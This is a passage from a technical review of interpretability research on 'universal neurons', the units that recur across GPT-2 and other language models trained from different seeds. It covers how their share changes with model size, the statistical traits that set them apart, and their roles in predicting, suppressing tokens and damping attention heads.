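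Size alone can't account for the three figures, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. Differences in training text, position encoding or dropout could each explain that gap. They can't explain the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which have all three in common. Either the two gaps have separate causes, or something specific to the small GPT-2 models raises their share.

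Duplicate neurons may be part of the answer. GPT-2 small has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models do, and the best-match rule counts every copy of a detector as universal. But this doesn't explain why the small models have more copies. A quirk of one training run may also be responsible. Both groups count from model a, so a quirk in that model would affect both figures. Repeating the count from models b to e would test this.

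Dravid and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They paired language models of roughly equal size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Because different families split text into different tokens, the researchers aligned the activations to a shared sequence of positions in the text. The number of matching neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Since these exponents are below 1, larger models have more matching neurons, but those neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total.

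The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.7, the number of shared neurons grows about 15-fold over that range, while their share of all neurons falls to less than a third of its starting value. With an exponent of 0.5, the number grows about 7-fold and the share falls to a seventh. The same trend appeared for neurons that matched across more than two families, and in image models with up to 5 billion parameters.

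The trend predicts part of the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 medium has 2.67 times as many neurons, so starting from GPT-2 small's 4.16 percent, its share should be between about 2.5 and 3.1 percent. The actual share is less than half the upper figure. The count doesn't follow the trend either. Dravid and colleagues found more shared neurons in larger models, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found fewer in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. The trend may not carry over exactly, because it comes from a different definition and from comparisons across families instead of seeds. Still, it suggests that the share falls with size, and that GPT-2 small's share is unusually high even after allowing for this.

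Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share to competition between features for a limited number of neurons. In their mathematical model, the feature ranked $r$ has a value to the network proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The most valuable features get neurons almost to themselves, which makes these neurons likely to recur in other networks. Less valuable features share neurons, in combinations that differ from one network to the next. A larger network can give more features their own neurons, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster.

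A cleaner test would vary size and seed while keeping everything else fixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models for this, with ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, including 45 new training runs. It analyses downstream task performance, internal representations and parameter changes during training. Counting universal neurons at each size would show whether their share falls steadily as models grow, and using nine comparison models per size instead of four would make the averages less noisy. The runs also differ in the order of their training text, so the counts would reflect that as well as the starting weights.

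### Whether a low share makes neurons the wrong unit

The preprint describes its low percentage of universal neurons as evidence against neurons as units of analysis. The inference is that if networks stored their features in single neurons, and different networks learned largely the same features, most neurons should recur. Few do, so networks must mostly store features in some other way. The journal version no longer draws this inference.

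The percentage does support the narrower claim that a randomly chosen neuron in GPT-2 medium is unlikely to have a close counterpart in a model trained from another seed, so explanations of individual neurons will mostly not transfer. But a neuron could be a useful unit for explaining one network and have no counterpart in another, for example because the other network assigned its neurons to different features. The count also includes only neurons whose excess correlation is above 0.5. This excludes a neuron with an excess of 0.3, although it matches single neurons considerably better than random mixtures, as one would expect if neurons mattered. Features learned by other methods also differ between training runs, so the argument from missing counterparts would count against them too, to some degree.

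A more direct test is whether a small number of neurons can account for something a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. The model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", and "do" to "does" after "The athletes that the managers like". The researchers measured the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb as the difference between the two forms' scores.

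They then looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this preference. They ranked the units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference survives. Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, and by 0 when every unit is fixed at its average. A circuit that restores a preference of 3.6 points then has a faithfulness of 0.9. Completeness is the same calculation with the circuit's units fixed and all the others left alone, so a good circuit has a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness close to 0.

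With about 200 neurons, Arora and colleagues came close to a perfect score on both. Their neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. They attribute earlier, less favourable results for neurons partly to the use of what a feed-forward layer adds to the model's internal state instead of the activations of its neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. The earlier method for estimating influence was also noisy in deep models, and a more precise one closed the remaining gap.

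Activations differ from outputs in having a privileged basis. No nonlinearity acts on the individual numbers in the layer's output, so a study that treats them as neurons tests axes that have no special role in the architecture. Neurons also have an advantage over sparse autoencoders because they are parts of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations and leaves an error that researchers can't interpret.

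The result covers one grammatical task with template sentences, though Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that encode steps in a chain of facts, such as going from a city to its state. It shows that few neurons are needed on a given task. It doesn't show that each of them responds to a single feature, and it doesn't test whether they recur in another model. It does contradict the preprint's remark in its general form, because neurons were workable units for at least some behaviours in a model far larger than GPT-2.

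In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a large set of rarely active features. They found that many of these features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. These "neuron features" are a minority of each transcoder's features, but they are active more than ten times as often as the rest and account for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

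They also trained transcoders for the same layer from different seeds, keeping the language model fixed. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, some 9,800 recurred in a second run, and about 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, of which 10,500 were neuron features. They say that only neuron features recur, which is too strong for the widest transcoders, where about half of the recurring features were something else. But over 90 percent of the neuron features recurred at both widths, so the method consistently finds neurons even though nothing in it favors them.

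In the same experiments, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but they scored noticeably worse over their whole activation range, which fits the idea that neurons are polysemantic. They also failed on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked for each one whether the best-matching unit was most active on it. This held for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. Neuron features were rare in early layers, possibly because neurons there are more polysemantic.

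Both studies used recent models that are much larger than GPT-2 and have a different kind of feed-forward layer, which applies a nonlinearity to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another. The studies' results therefore apply to GPT-2 only by analogy. For GPT-2, the evidence on whether neurons are useful units comes from examining the 1 to 5 percent that pass the threshold and comparing them with the rest.

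## The traits that set universal neurons apart

Gurnee and colleagues needed five models to find the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium. They then examined whether these neurons look unusual within a single model by computing eight statistics for every neuron in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The first four in the table describe the neuron's values on the 100 million tokens, and the others depend only on its weights.

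| Trait | Definition | Universal neurons, compared with their layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pre-activation | Average pre-activation over all tokens | Strongly negative |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the activation is above zero | Low |
| Pre-activation skew | How lopsided the distribution of pre-activations is | Very high |
| Pre-activation kurtosis | How heavy the tails of that distribution are | Very high |
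| Input bias | The constant in the neuron's pre-activation | Strongly negative |
| Weight norm | Squared length of the input weights plus that of the output weights | Large |
| Input-output cosine | Cosine of the angle between the input and output weights | High |
| Unembedding kurtosis | How unevenly the output weights align with the tokens of the vocabulary | High |

The study calls activation frequency "activation sparsity", which can mislead, because a neuron with a high value is active often.

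### Percentiles within a layer

Gurnee and colleagues converted each neuron's raw values to percentiles within its layer, so a weight norm at the 90th percentile is larger than that of 90 percent of the layer's neurons. This puts every trait on the same scale, from 0 to 100, and allows comparisons between layers and models.

It also removes differences that come only from depth. Suppose a model has two layers of 1,000 neurons each, with weight norms spread evenly between 10 and 20 in the first layer and between 0 and 10 in the second. If 90 of the 100 universal neurons are in the first layer, and all 100 have typical norms for their layer, they would average about the 70th percentile of the whole model only because most of them are in the layer with larger weights. Within their own layers, they would average the 50th percentile.

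Percentiles don't show how large a difference is. A neuron at the 99th percentile of weight norm could have ten times the typical norm or only slightly more. Percentiles also make it easy to overlook how few universal neurons there are. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, of which an average of about 52 are universal. The top tenth of a layer contains about 410 neurons, so even if every universal neuron were in it, they would make up only 13 percent of it.

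### Skew and kurtosis

To compute skew and kurtosis, subtract the mean $\mu$ from each pre-activation $z$ and divide by the standard deviation $s$. Skew is the average cube of the result, and kurtosis is the average fourth power:

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^3\right] \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]$$

A Gaussian distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some software subtracts 3 from the kurtosis, so anyone repeating the measurement should check which convention their software uses.

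If a neuron's pre-activation is −2 on 99 percent of tokens and +5 on the 1 percent where its feature is present, its mean is −1.93 and its standard deviation is about 0.70. That puts −2 at 0.1 standard deviations below the mean and +5 at 9.95 above it. The tokens at +5 contribute $0.01 \times 9.95^3$, or about 9.8, to the skew and $0.01 \times 9.95^4$, or about 98, to the kurtosis, while the tokens at −2 contribute almost nothing to either.

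Real neurons are noisier. Adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to this neuron lowers its skew to about 1.8 and its kurtosis to about 13, because the noise increases the standard deviation and the feature no longer stands out as much. The effect depends on how common the feature is:

| Share of tokens with the feature | Skew without noise | Kurtosis without noise | Skew with noise | Kurtosis with noise |
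|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 98 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 998 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

Without noise, a rarer feature always gives a higher kurtosis. With noise, a detector for a very rare feature looks almost Gaussian, because too few tokens have the feature to affect the average much. A neuron with a kurtosis near 3 may therefore still have a specific function.

Gurnee and colleagues found that most non-universal neurons have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. A neuron that adds up many weak, independent signals would look like this, because the central limit theorem makes such a sum approximately Gaussian if no signal dominates. If a neuron responds equally to $n$ independent features, its skew is that of a single feature divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and the amount by which its kurtosis exceeds 3 is divided by $n$. With 100 features like the noiseless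 one above, the skew falls from 9.8 to about 1 and the kurtosis from 98 to about 4. If half of the features lower the pre-activation, the skew is 0.

Universal neurons usually have negative pre-activations but occasionally very positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that one would expect this of monosemantic neurons. But a neuron that responds to a few unrelated features would have a similar distribution of pre-activations. If the noisy neuron above responded equally strongly to three independent features, each on 1 percent of tokens, its skew would be about 2.6 and its kurtosis about 14, both slightly higher than with one feature. Skew and kurtosis can thus distinguish neurons with a few strong features from neurons with many weak ones, but not neurons with one strong feature from neurons with three.

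### Mean, activation frequency and bias

According to Gurnee and colleagues, universal neurons have a large negative bias, which makes their mean pre-activation strongly negative, so they activate on fewer tokens.

The bias acts as a threshold. Suppose a neuron's input weights contribute 7 to its pre-activation when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, plus the same noise as before. With a bias of 0, the neuron would be active on half of all ordinary tokens. A bias of −2 reduces this to 2.3 percent, and a bias of −4 to about 0.003 percent, while the neuron still almost always responds to the feature. A negative bias is therefore useful for a neuron dedicated to a rare feature, because it keeps the neuron from adding noise to the internal state on most ordinary tokens.

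The same example shows that activation frequency overstates how often a neuron detects its feature. With a bias of −2, the neuron is active on about 3.3 percent of tokens, but its feature is present on only 1 percent. More than two thirds of its positive activations are noise, and most of these are small.

The study's neuron biases differ from those stored in a model's files because they include the effect of layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each feed-forward part. This step multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each input weight by the matching factor, and added to the bias the sum of each original input weight times its offset. For a neuron with a bias of −0.5, two input weights of 1 and −2, and offsets of 0.3 and 0.4, the adjusted bias is $-0.5 + 0.3 - 0.8 = -1.0$. They also centred the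 input weights, output weights and unembedding around zero to remove components that have no effect on the model's predictions and would distort the cosines.

### Weight norm

All the models in the study used weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights. In its simplest form, training minimises the prediction loss $L$ plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights $\mathbf{w}$:

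$$L(\mathbf{w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that doesn't improve the predictions shrinks towards zero, because shrinking it lowers the penalty without making the predictions worse. Once training settles, the two terms balance, so the gradient of $L$ equals $-\lambda\mathbf{w}$. Shrinking all of a neuron's weights by 1 percent would then raise the loss by about $0.01\,\lambda\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$. The same percentage shrinkage therefore raises the loss four times as much for a neuron with twice the weight norm. The relation is only approximate in practice, because language models use optimisers that rescale the gradients and training usually stops before everything settles.

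This is why Gurnee and colleagues interpret the large norms of universal neurons as a sign that these neurons are important to the model. The result concerns small changes and doesn't predict how much the loss would rise if someone removed the neuron, because other neurons might do the same job.

A large norm is also a poor guide to which neurons are worth studying. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest norms in GPT-2 medium activate on the beginning-of-sequence token. One exception, the neuron with the 15th largest norm, is an entropy neuron, a type that adjusts how confident the model's predictions are. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues also describe entropy neurons as having unusually high weight norms.

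### Output weights and the vocabulary

The remaining traits concern what a neuron writes to the internal state. The unembedding matrix turns the final internal state into a score for each vocabulary token, using one vector per token. Activating a neuron directly raises a token's score if the neuron's output weights point in the same direction as the token's vector, and lowers it if they point in the opposite direction. Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine between a neuron's output weights and every token's vector, then took the kurtosis of these cosines.

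A high kurtosis means that the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. For example, the cosines between a random direction and GPT-2 medium's 50,257 token vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 and a kurtosis close to 3. If a neuron had a cosine of 0.3 with 100 of these tokens, the kurtosis would rise to about 15, although those tokens are only 0.2 percent of the vocabulary. A cosine of −0.3 would give the same result, since kurtosis doesn't depend on the sign.

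Universal neurons rank high on this trait. One plausible reason is that every training run uses the same vocabulary. The directions that represent intermediate results can differ between runs, but every run has to predict the same tokens from the same text, so it makes sense for several networks to develop a neuron for the same group of related tokens.

Ranking neurons by kurtosis can show that a neuron affects particular tokens, but not that it affects several separate groups of them. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, used kurtosis to split a neuron's weights into "vocabulary channels", each covering a set of related tokens. In one neuron of Google's Gemma 2 2B, positive activations promote words such as "positive" and "negative", while negative activations promote "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

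### How much of the pattern comes from the measure

Some of these traits may distinguish universal neurons because of how the study defines universality. Correlating activations after GeLU favours neurons that stay below zero on most text, as the noise example in the section on measuring similarity showed. A search based on that correlation would find more neurons with a negative mean, a low activation frequency and a high skew even if frequently active neurons were just as similar across models.

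The rotated baseline favours rare neurons too. A random mixture of 4,096 neurons has an approximately Gaussian distribution if no single signal dominates it, and a Gaussian quantity can't closely track a neuron that is almost always off. Suppose a neuron has one fixed activation when its feature is present, on a share $p$ of tokens, and is zero otherwise. Its highest possible correlation with any Gaussian quantity is

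$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian and $c$ is the value it exceeds with probability $p$. With the cut-off of 0.5, this maximum determines how close a match must be to be certain of passing:

| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | Highest possible baseline | Best match that is certain to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | None |
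| 10% | 0.59 | None |
| 1% | 0.27 | Above 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | Above 0.61 |

"None" means that even an exact copy might not be enough. The baselines in the table are upper limits that assume Gaussian mixtures. Actual baselines may be much lower, but they can be higher if many neurons in the layer share a strong signal, which makes the mixtures non-Gaussian.

A large weight norm or high unembedding kurtosis can't raise a neuron's score by itself, because Pearson correlation ignores scale and doesn't use the output weights. These two traits are better evidence than the others that universal neurons really differ from the rest. They could still depend indirectly on activation frequency, for instance if neurons that respond rarely but strongly tend to need large weights.

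To help settle this, a researcher could match each universal neuron with a non-universal neuron from the same layer that has nearly the same activation frequency, then compare the two groups on the other traits. If the universal neurons still had larger norms and higher kurtosis, activation frequency alone couldn't explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues report no such comparison.

Another useful control would test the method on known matches. A researcher could copy a neuron, add noise to the copy's pre-activations, apply GeLU, and check whether the method matches the copy to the original. Repeating this for neurons with different activation frequencies would show how many true matches the method misses among frequently active neurons. Without these controls, the results show that the universal neurons found by this method are mostly rarely active, but not that most neurons shared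 across networks are rarely active.

### Could the traits replace a second model?

Researchers rarely have several copies of a large model that differ only in their seeds. If the traits identified universal neurons reliably, researchers could find these neurons using a single model. Measuring the weight traits doesn't require running the model on any text.

Universal neurons are hard to identify from these traits because they make up only 1.27 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium. A test based on the traits that correctly classified 90 percent of both universal and non-universal neurons would flag about 1,130 of the 1,253 universal neurons, but also about 9,700 of the 97,051 others. Only about one in ten flagged neurons would be universal. Even a test that was right 99 percent of the time would flag about 970 non-universal neurons alongside 1,240 universal ones.

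The same 90 percent test would do better on GPT-2 small, where 4.16 percent of neurons are universal. About 28 percent of the neurons it flagged there would be universal. The test's usefulness for a new model would therefore depend on that model's share of universal neurons, which nobody would know without a second model to compare it with.

Combining traits helps only if they provide different information. If two traits each gave a test with 90 percent accuracy and their errors were independent, about 1,010 universal neurons and 970 others would pass both tests, so about half of the flagged neurons would be universal. But the bias, mean pre-activation and activation frequency largely measure the same thing, and the skew and kurtosis both depend on the same rare, strong activations. Adding the weight norm or the unembedding kurtosis to a test based on pre-activations would probably help more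 than adding another pre-activation statistic.

The traits could still narrow the search. A researcher with two models could use the 90 percent test to pick 10,800 neurons in the first model and correlate only those with all the neurons in the second. This would reduce the matrix of running totals from 39 to about 4.3 gigabytes and lose about a tenth of the universal neurons. The 90 percent accuracy is an assumption, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't build a classifier from the traits. Someone who did would also need to test it on a model it wasn't fitted to.

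### Frequent activation and opposed weights

The input-output cosine measures whether a neuron writes in the same direction it reads from. If the input weights are $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and the output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}, \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

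An active neuron strengthens the signal that activated it if its cosine is positive and weakens that signal if its cosine is negative. Two random directions in GPT-2 medium's internal state would almost always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

Universal neurons have a high cosine similarity between their input and output weights compared with other neurons in their layers, but Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest pattern in neurons that aren't universal. Almost all neurons that activate very often have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have a low excess correlation. The cosine similarities also seem to stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. The researchers say they don't fully understand this pattern.

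Universal neurons may rank high in cosine within their layer only because they are rarely active. If the most frequently active neurons in a layer have strongly negative cosines, rarely active ones will rank above them even if their own cosines are not unusual.

A neuron that is nearly always active is close to a linear function, because GeLU barely changes strongly positive pre-activations. Suppose the internal state has a component of 4 along the neuron's input direction, the input weights have length 1 and the bias is 1, so the pre-activation is 5. If the output weights have length 0.5 and their cosine similarity with the input weights is −0.8, the neuron changes that component by $5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.8) = -2$. Ignoring layer normalisation, this halves the component, from 4 to 2. The neuron also adds a component of 1.5 at right angles to the input direction. It is less clear why training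 produces such neurons.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines the relation between input and output weights more closely in 12 recent models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. These models have gated neurons, which multiply one weighted sum of the internal state by a function of another. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the input and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons enrich the model's representation of concepts, a step in recalling facts, while the later ones may sharpen the prediction.

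This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the opposed weights are mostly in early layers. Gated neurons, unlike GPT-2's, can also have strongly negative activations, so a negative cosine can weaken a signal of either sign. Gerstner and Schütze compared weights across depth and didn't explain why frequently active neurons in particular should have opposed weights.

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) studied models with GeLU neurons, which are closer to GPT-2. The researchers trained models with 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters, from three seeds each. For each neuron, they adjusted the input weights for the slope of GeLU and for layer normalisation, averaged the result over a sample of text, and took its dot product with the output weights. A negative result means the neuron works against the direction it responds to.

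In the largest of these models, 83.2 percent of neurons had a negative result after training, compared with half before. The share was 98.5 percent among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute values. In the two larger sizes, the unadjusted weights gave the same sign for 96 to 99 percent of neurons, so the finding can be compared with the cosines in GPT-2.

The adjustment suggests a link to activation frequency, although it doesn't explain the pattern. The slope of GeLU is close to 1 when a neuron is strongly active and close to 0 when it is strongly inactive, so the adjusted input weights are roughly proportional to how often the neuron is active. With the same original weights, a neuron active on 80 percent of tokens would score about 40 times higher than one active on 2 percent. The strongest neurons by this measure are likely to include many frequently active ones, and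 nearly all of the strongest neurons are opposed, as in GPT-2. But Oh and colleagues found the strongest opposition in the middle layers, while the frequently active neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

In one experiment, they shuffled the output weights among the neurons of a layer partway through training and then continued training. Each neuron's output weights gradually turned back towards its original ones, while its input weights barely moved. Most of the increase in loss disappeared before the output weights had moved halfway back. After three of the four shuffles, the loss returned to the level of an undisturbed run, even though the original weights had come back only partly. So the model doesn't need the exact pairing of input and output weights to predict well, but training tends to restore it.

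Oh and colleagues also trained small models on text whose tokens had been shuffled, which kept the frequency of each token the same. The strongest neurons no longer had consistently opposed weights. The pattern therefore depends on something that models learn from the order of real text, and not just on the architecture, the optimiser or how common each token is. They couldn't identify which property of ordered text matters, and they leave open why training favours opposed weights.

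In checkpoints from Stanford's GPT-2 replicas, each layer's strongest neurons developed opposed weights within a few hundred training steps, except at the ends of the network. The layers did so in the same order in all five seeds. A property of whole layers can therefore recur across seeds even though frequently active neurons with opposed weights have few close counterparts in other seeds.

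## What universal neurons respond to and what they do

To find out what text activates universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no question about a token, such as whether it contains a digit or is all capitals. Some tests are based on the vocabulary itself, and others on labels from spaCy, a software package that identifies each word's part of speech and grammatical role.

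### Scoring a yes-or-no description

A good description of a neuron should separate the tokens on which it is active from the rest. The score measures how much less the activations vary once the test has split the tokens into a "yes" group and a "no" group. Write $\mathbf{v}$ for the neuron's activations, $\mathbf{y}$ for the answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), $\beta$ for the share of yes answers and $\sigma^2$ for variance. The reduction in variance is

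$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

It is 1 if the answer fully determines the activation and 0 if the neuron's average activation is the same in both groups. Regression trees, a standard prediction method, split their data using the same quantity.

The first comma neuron from the six-token example has activations 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2, with a variance of about 2.33. The test "is the token a comma?" splits these into a yes group of 4 and 2, with a variance of 1, and a no group of four zeros, with a variance of 0. A third of the tokens are commas, so the weighted average of the two variances is $\frac{1}{3} \times 1$, or about 0.33, and the score is $1 - 0.33/2.33$, or about 0.86.

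The test "is the token a noun?" scores 0.43 on the same six tokens, although the neuron has nothing to do with nouns. The neuron is inactive on all three nouns, so a yes answer predicts a low activation. In ordinary text, most tokens that aren't nouns aren't commas either, so the score would fall close to zero.

For a yes-or-no test, the score equals the square of the Pearson correlation between the activations and the list of ones and zeros. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a second, rarer feature, a weakness shared with the search for matching neurons. The neuron in the earlier example, which activates at 5 on both commas (1 percent of tokens) and the names of chemicals (0.1 percent), scores 0.91 on the comma test.

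### Six families of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues grouped the universal neurons into a partial taxonomy, which they describe qualitatively. The table numbers layers from 0, as the study does.

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or piece of a word | Mostly layers 0–1 |
| Alphabet | One letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | A subclass of the single-token neurons |
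| Previous-token | A property of the token before the current one | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token's place in the context | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar features | No particular depth |
| Topic | A subject, place or kind of document | No depth given |

Single-token neurons, which the study calls unigram neurons, were the most common type. This is partly due to the method, because a test for a single token, such as whether the token is *an*, is easy to write and check.

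These neurons often have near duplicates that respond to the same word but can treat its variants differently. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a common word often has four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front. The same letters can also be part of a longer word, as "an" is in "anagram" and "Gigantism". One neuron may respond to "an" only as a whole word while another responds to it everywhere. Each token already has an embedding, the list of numbers with which the model first represents it. The researchers take these neurons as a sign that the embedding can't hold everything the model uses about a token, and that the first layers extend it.

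For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one alphabet neuron has an excess correlation above 0.5. Yes-or-no tests describe these neurons poorly because the neurons respond more strongly to some tokens than to others. Suppose a neuron activates at 6 on the letter "b" alone, which makes up 0.1 percent of tokens, and at 2 on other tokens that begin with "b", which make up 3 percent. The test "is the token the letter *b*?" would score only 0.23, while "does the token begin with *b*?" would score 0.90. The second test scores higher but doesn't capture the neuron's much stronger response to the single letter, which is one reason to inspect neurons manually.

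After finding by chance a neuron that activates after a comma, the researchers reran the single-token tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more neurons that respond to the previous token. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so these neurons depend on attention heads in the same or earlier layers to bring in information about the previous token. Later layers can also get that information directly through attention, so removing a previous-token neuron may have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

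To identify position neurons, Gurnee and colleagues measured the mutual information between activation and position, following a procedure that Elena Voita and colleagues had applied to Meta's OPT models in 2023. A yes-or-no test isn't suitable because a neuron might respond in waves across the context or fade gradually from its start. Like the single-token neurons, the position neurons seem redundant, because GPT-2 already adds a learned list of numbers for each position to the internal state before the first layer, and this could convey the same information with less variation.

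Using spaCy's syntax labels, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to basic grammatical features. Topics are harder to label automatically. For these, they used the name of the part of the Pile each text came from, along with topics that a statistical model extracted and the researchers labelled by hand. They found a neuron for medical text and separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Many others are always active on text that isn't in English. The researchers say that these labels miss many interpretable neurons, so the number of topic neurons they found is a lower limit.

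### Roles that recur in the weights

The tests above concern the inputs that activate a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for universality in what neurons do, which they inferred from the output weights. This kind of universality requires the same type of neuron to appear in every model, at about the same depth and in similar numbers, but individual neurons don't need counterparts in other models that activate on the same text.

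The simplest role is to change the scores of particular tokens directly. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights, $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, gives the approximate change in every token's score when the neuron is active. It is approximate because later layers can also read what the neuron wrote, and because the final layer normalisation rescales everything. The distribution of these changes over the vocabulary distinguishes three types:

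- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens and barely affects the rest, which gives the distribution a high kurtosis and a positive skew. One in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set, so the kurtosis is high and the skew is negative. One lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
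- A partition neuron raises the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other, so the variance is high. One favours tokens that begin with a space over those that don't.

The skew distinguishes positive cosines from negative ones, which the kurtosis does not. In the earlier example of a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 to 100 tokens, the skew is about 1.4. If the cosines were −0.3, it would be about −1.4.

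Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types. The researchers also computed the same statistics for every neuron, universal or not, in the five medium models. In all five, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the layers until the end, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens, which might have caused this pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

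Later work also found prediction and suppression neurons mainly in the late layers of other models. Gerstner and Schütze chose six of these neurons in OLMo-7B as case studies, and all six were in the last layers, where they say such neurons tend to appear. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers models that pass the internal state through the same block of layers several times before a final block. In most of them, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the final block, which runs only once. One model, Ouro, also has some in the repeated block.

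Suppression neurons activate much more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons activate when such a token is plausible but not certain. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability that the next token is a year, in contexts where a year follows only 77 percent of the time. Lowering the scores of all years by 1 brings the probability down to about 77 percent. This makes the prediction worse whenever a year does follow, which is most of the time, but the average loss, counting only whether the next token is a year, falls from about 0.61 to 0.54.

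Several prediction and suppression neurons often affect the same set of tokens. The researchers see this as evidence that the model combines many imperfect estimates of, for example, whether a year comes next. They also use it to amend a 2022 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts. They argue that late layers build predictions by promoting some concepts and suppressing others. The distributions of weights support the claim about promotion and suppression well. The evidence for combined estimates is limited to a few examples and the activation pattern, and a test of whether the neurons' errors are independent would strengthen it.

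### Neurons that turn attention heads down

Other neurons affect the attention heads of later layers. For each token, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the beginning-of-sequence token. Because no token comes before it, the vector a head takes from it is the same in every text. In GPT-2 medium's median head, that vector is also 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

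A head that attends to the beginning-of-sequence token is therefore almost switched off. If the token has half of a head's attention weight and its attention score rises by 2, after the usual scaling, its weight rises to 88 percent, leaving 12 percent for the actual text.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that could cause such a shift. A head computes a query vector from the current token's internal state with a matrix $\mathbf{W}_Q$, and a key vector from each token it might attend to. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that token gets. With the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1 and $\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$ as the key of the beginning-of-sequence token, the researchers computed

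$$h = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{\top}\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$$

A neuron with positive $h$ should increase the head's attention to that token and so reduce the head's output, while one with negative $h$ should do the opposite.

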